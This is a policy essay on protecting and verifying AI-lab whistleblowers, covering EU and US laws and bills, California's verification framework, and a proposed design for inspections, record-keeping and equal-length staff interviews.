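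In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous messages. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that the EU's whistleblower directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive reply within three months. American law would benefit from similar deadlines. Ganz and Koch both helped with the AI Office's channel, so they are not neutral about it. The directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but EU law would probably do little to stop a Californian employer from firing them.

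No US federal whistleblower law was written specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections. The amendment was still awaiting a vote in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the defence bill the best chance of getting the protections to a vote. The amendment would help employees who see a serious danger that no law forbids, which is common with new technology.

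### Whether the recipient can check the claim

Whistleblower laws govern what a company may do to someone who reports a concern, but whether the law protects that person doesn't show whether their claim is true. To check the claim, whoever receives the report needs access to the lab's records and people who understand them.

On June 27, 2026, a monitoring alert gave OpenAI staff an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, 11 days before the models escaped to the internet. An employee could have reported the alert that day to California's attorney general, whose office can demand documents when it suspects a breach of state law. But when Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, it gave the company 25 days to answer. California would have needed to move much faster to prevent the attack.

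If the alert had revealed a danger but no breach, the attorney general would have had no clear mandate to step in, according to LawAI. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make the labs change anything. LawAI also found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

The EU has gone furthest. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and get access to a model to evaluate it. But these powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in ended, and the office may not have enough skilled staff to use them quickly.

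American lawmakers have proposed similar powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Evaluators already working inside a lab could look at a disputed log the same day. However, the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

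California is building a system of private verifiers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The announcement also recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. This is still a proposal, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on it from January.

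### Interviews with everyone

Researchers who study treaties on AI have considered a harder version of this problem, in which a government might punish its own citizens for revealing a violation. Baker and colleagues included whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification. The programmes would be narrow and keep reports private. Inspectors would use the interviews to look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. Both methods are simple and have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

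Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. If each person who knows about a skipped test has a 10 percent chance of telling an inspector, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people will tell is:

1 − 0.9^n

Suppose each person who knows about a problem has a 10 percent chance of telling an inspector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is then 27 percent with three people and 88 percent with 20. Colleagues influence one another, so the second figure is probably too high. The inspector can still improve the odds by meeting everyone who might know, not just the people the company suggests.

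Interviews can expose a source, though. If an inspector spends two hours with one engineer and ten minutes with everyone else, managers will guess who had something to say. Inspectors can avoid this by giving every member of the team a private interview of the same length, including those with little to report. For a team of 40, half-hour interviews would take 20 hours, or about a day for three inspectors. The company would know that somebody may have talked but have no reason to suspect any one person. This method protects people much less on a team of three, so an inspector should interview neighbouring teams too.

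The same method would improve an ordinary investigation. Using equal visits, investigators could find many of the witnesses that Alabama wanted from OpenAI without making a list of the company's critics.

### A minimum design

No existing system combines everything that an outsider needs. A workable one would have at least five parts.

The law should require labs to keep records of each required safety test, including the plan, the start and end times, the hash of the model, the results and the release decision. It should also require security records, including access lists, approved exceptions to the rules and incident tickets. Without this duty, a missing record is only weak evidence that the lab skipped a test. Ganz and Koch recommend giving whistleblowers at least three years to bring a retaliation claim, so labs should keep the records at least that long. They should also enter the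 records in a tamper-evident log and publish the log's root.

Reports should go to an office with its own technical staff, who can recognise that a log in UTC may make a test look late, or that a checkpoint isn't the model the lab tested. An office that has to ask the lab to explain every file will depend on the company it is investigating. The office could hire registered auditors for specialised work but should decide for itself what to examine. It should also have to reply to employees within fixed deadlines, because those who expect no response have little reason to risk reporting.

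Insiders need a lawful way to hand over confidential files. SB 53 already stops labs from using contracts to block protected disclosures, but an engineer may still wonder whether copying a log is theft. The law should say that giving relevant files to the office is legal, and that this protection doesn't cover giving them to a newspaper or a competitor. In most cases the engineer shouldn't have to copy anything. It would be safer to tell the office the file's name, location and hash and let inspectors collect it. The engineer should keep a copy only if the lab might destroy the original, and the law should allow that.

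The office needs the power to enter a lab at short notice, copy original records, run the model and interview staff. A private auditor can leave if the lab refuses access, but it can't force the lab to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would help, but a lab with something serious to hide might prefer a bad report to disclosure. A legal power to inspect, backed by large fines, would make refusal harder.

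Finally, the office should publish its findings, which California does not require. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 says that reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. This protects the people who send them, but the public may never learn whether a claim was true. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report on these disclosures, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information. A short finding on each serious claim would be much more useful and could leave out technical details. The lab should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication but should not be able to block it.

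For the shortened test, the engineer would give the office the name of the test and the folder that holds the log. Inspectors would arrive within days, copy the log and the list of computing jobs, and interview everyone on the team equally. Their finding might read: "The company's framework required a ten-day test. The test ran for three days and did not resume before release." This would confirm the engineer's claim without revealing anything that could help a hacker or a competitor. If the inspectors found that another team had finished the test, they could publish that instead.

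### Objections to the design

Inspectors could learn trade secrets, and labs will object to inspections for that reason. Checking some claims requires access to sensitive material, but most of the records in this design are dates, decisions and lists of names, which are much less valuable than a training method. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. Inspectors could be allowed to read the most valuable files only on the lab's premises, and could have to wait before working for a competitor. Some risk would remain because they would remember what they had read.

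Giving another organisation access also gives attackers another target. An agency that stored model weights or lists of weaknesses for several labs would be a very attractive one, so it should leave such material at the labs and keep only hashes, notes and findings. The names of its sources would also need strong protection. LawAI criticises California's external channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality, which is a serious gap even if journalists can't request the reports.

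Some accusations will be false. The usual legal standard protects people who reasonably believe what they report, so it also protects honest mistakes. Requiring proof before protecting anyone would exclude most insiders, because the proof is on the lab's systems. The office can reduce the harm from false claims by keeping each claim confidential until it has checked the records, and by asking for a date, a test or a system that it can look up. A false claim with those details is often quick to disprove. News of an inspection could still leak and hurt a listed company such as Anthropic before anyone knew the result. But labs already face this risk whenever an insider goes to the press, and in that case no inspector can clear them.

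A harder problem is that the labs might capture the people who check them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said that several had privately agreed with a statement criticising the company but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor, and outsiders cannot check private conversations with unnamed groups. But the incentive he describes is plausible, because many people who understand these models have worked for a lab or might want to.

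Some policy experts have also moved to AI labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 people on how California should put SB 53 into practice, discloses that one of them has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Ball also contributed to the auditing proposal. Disclosing these moves lets readers judge whether either document is biased, which the moves alone don't show. They are a sign of how small the pool of experts is, and a strict ban on former lab employees might leave too few competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let former employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. Assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some audits would also help. Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too, since they may want jobs at the labs or answer to politicians who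 dislike one company.

The last objection is that people will write less if an inspector may read their messages. A researcher who would now type "I think this test is worthless" in a chat channel might say it over lunch instead, and the lab could lose a useful warning. This would probably happen to some extent under any system with real powers. The design limits the damage by relying first on records that software can create automatically, such as when a test began and ended. Inspectors should ask for private messages only when those records leave an important question open, such as who ordered the test to stop. The law should also protect staff who raise concerns as part of their normal work. Ganz and Koch warn that a lab could otherwise argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job and so wasn't a whistleblower. With that protection, researchers would have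 a good reason to keep putting warnings in writing, because a written warning would give them dated evidence if the lab later punished them.
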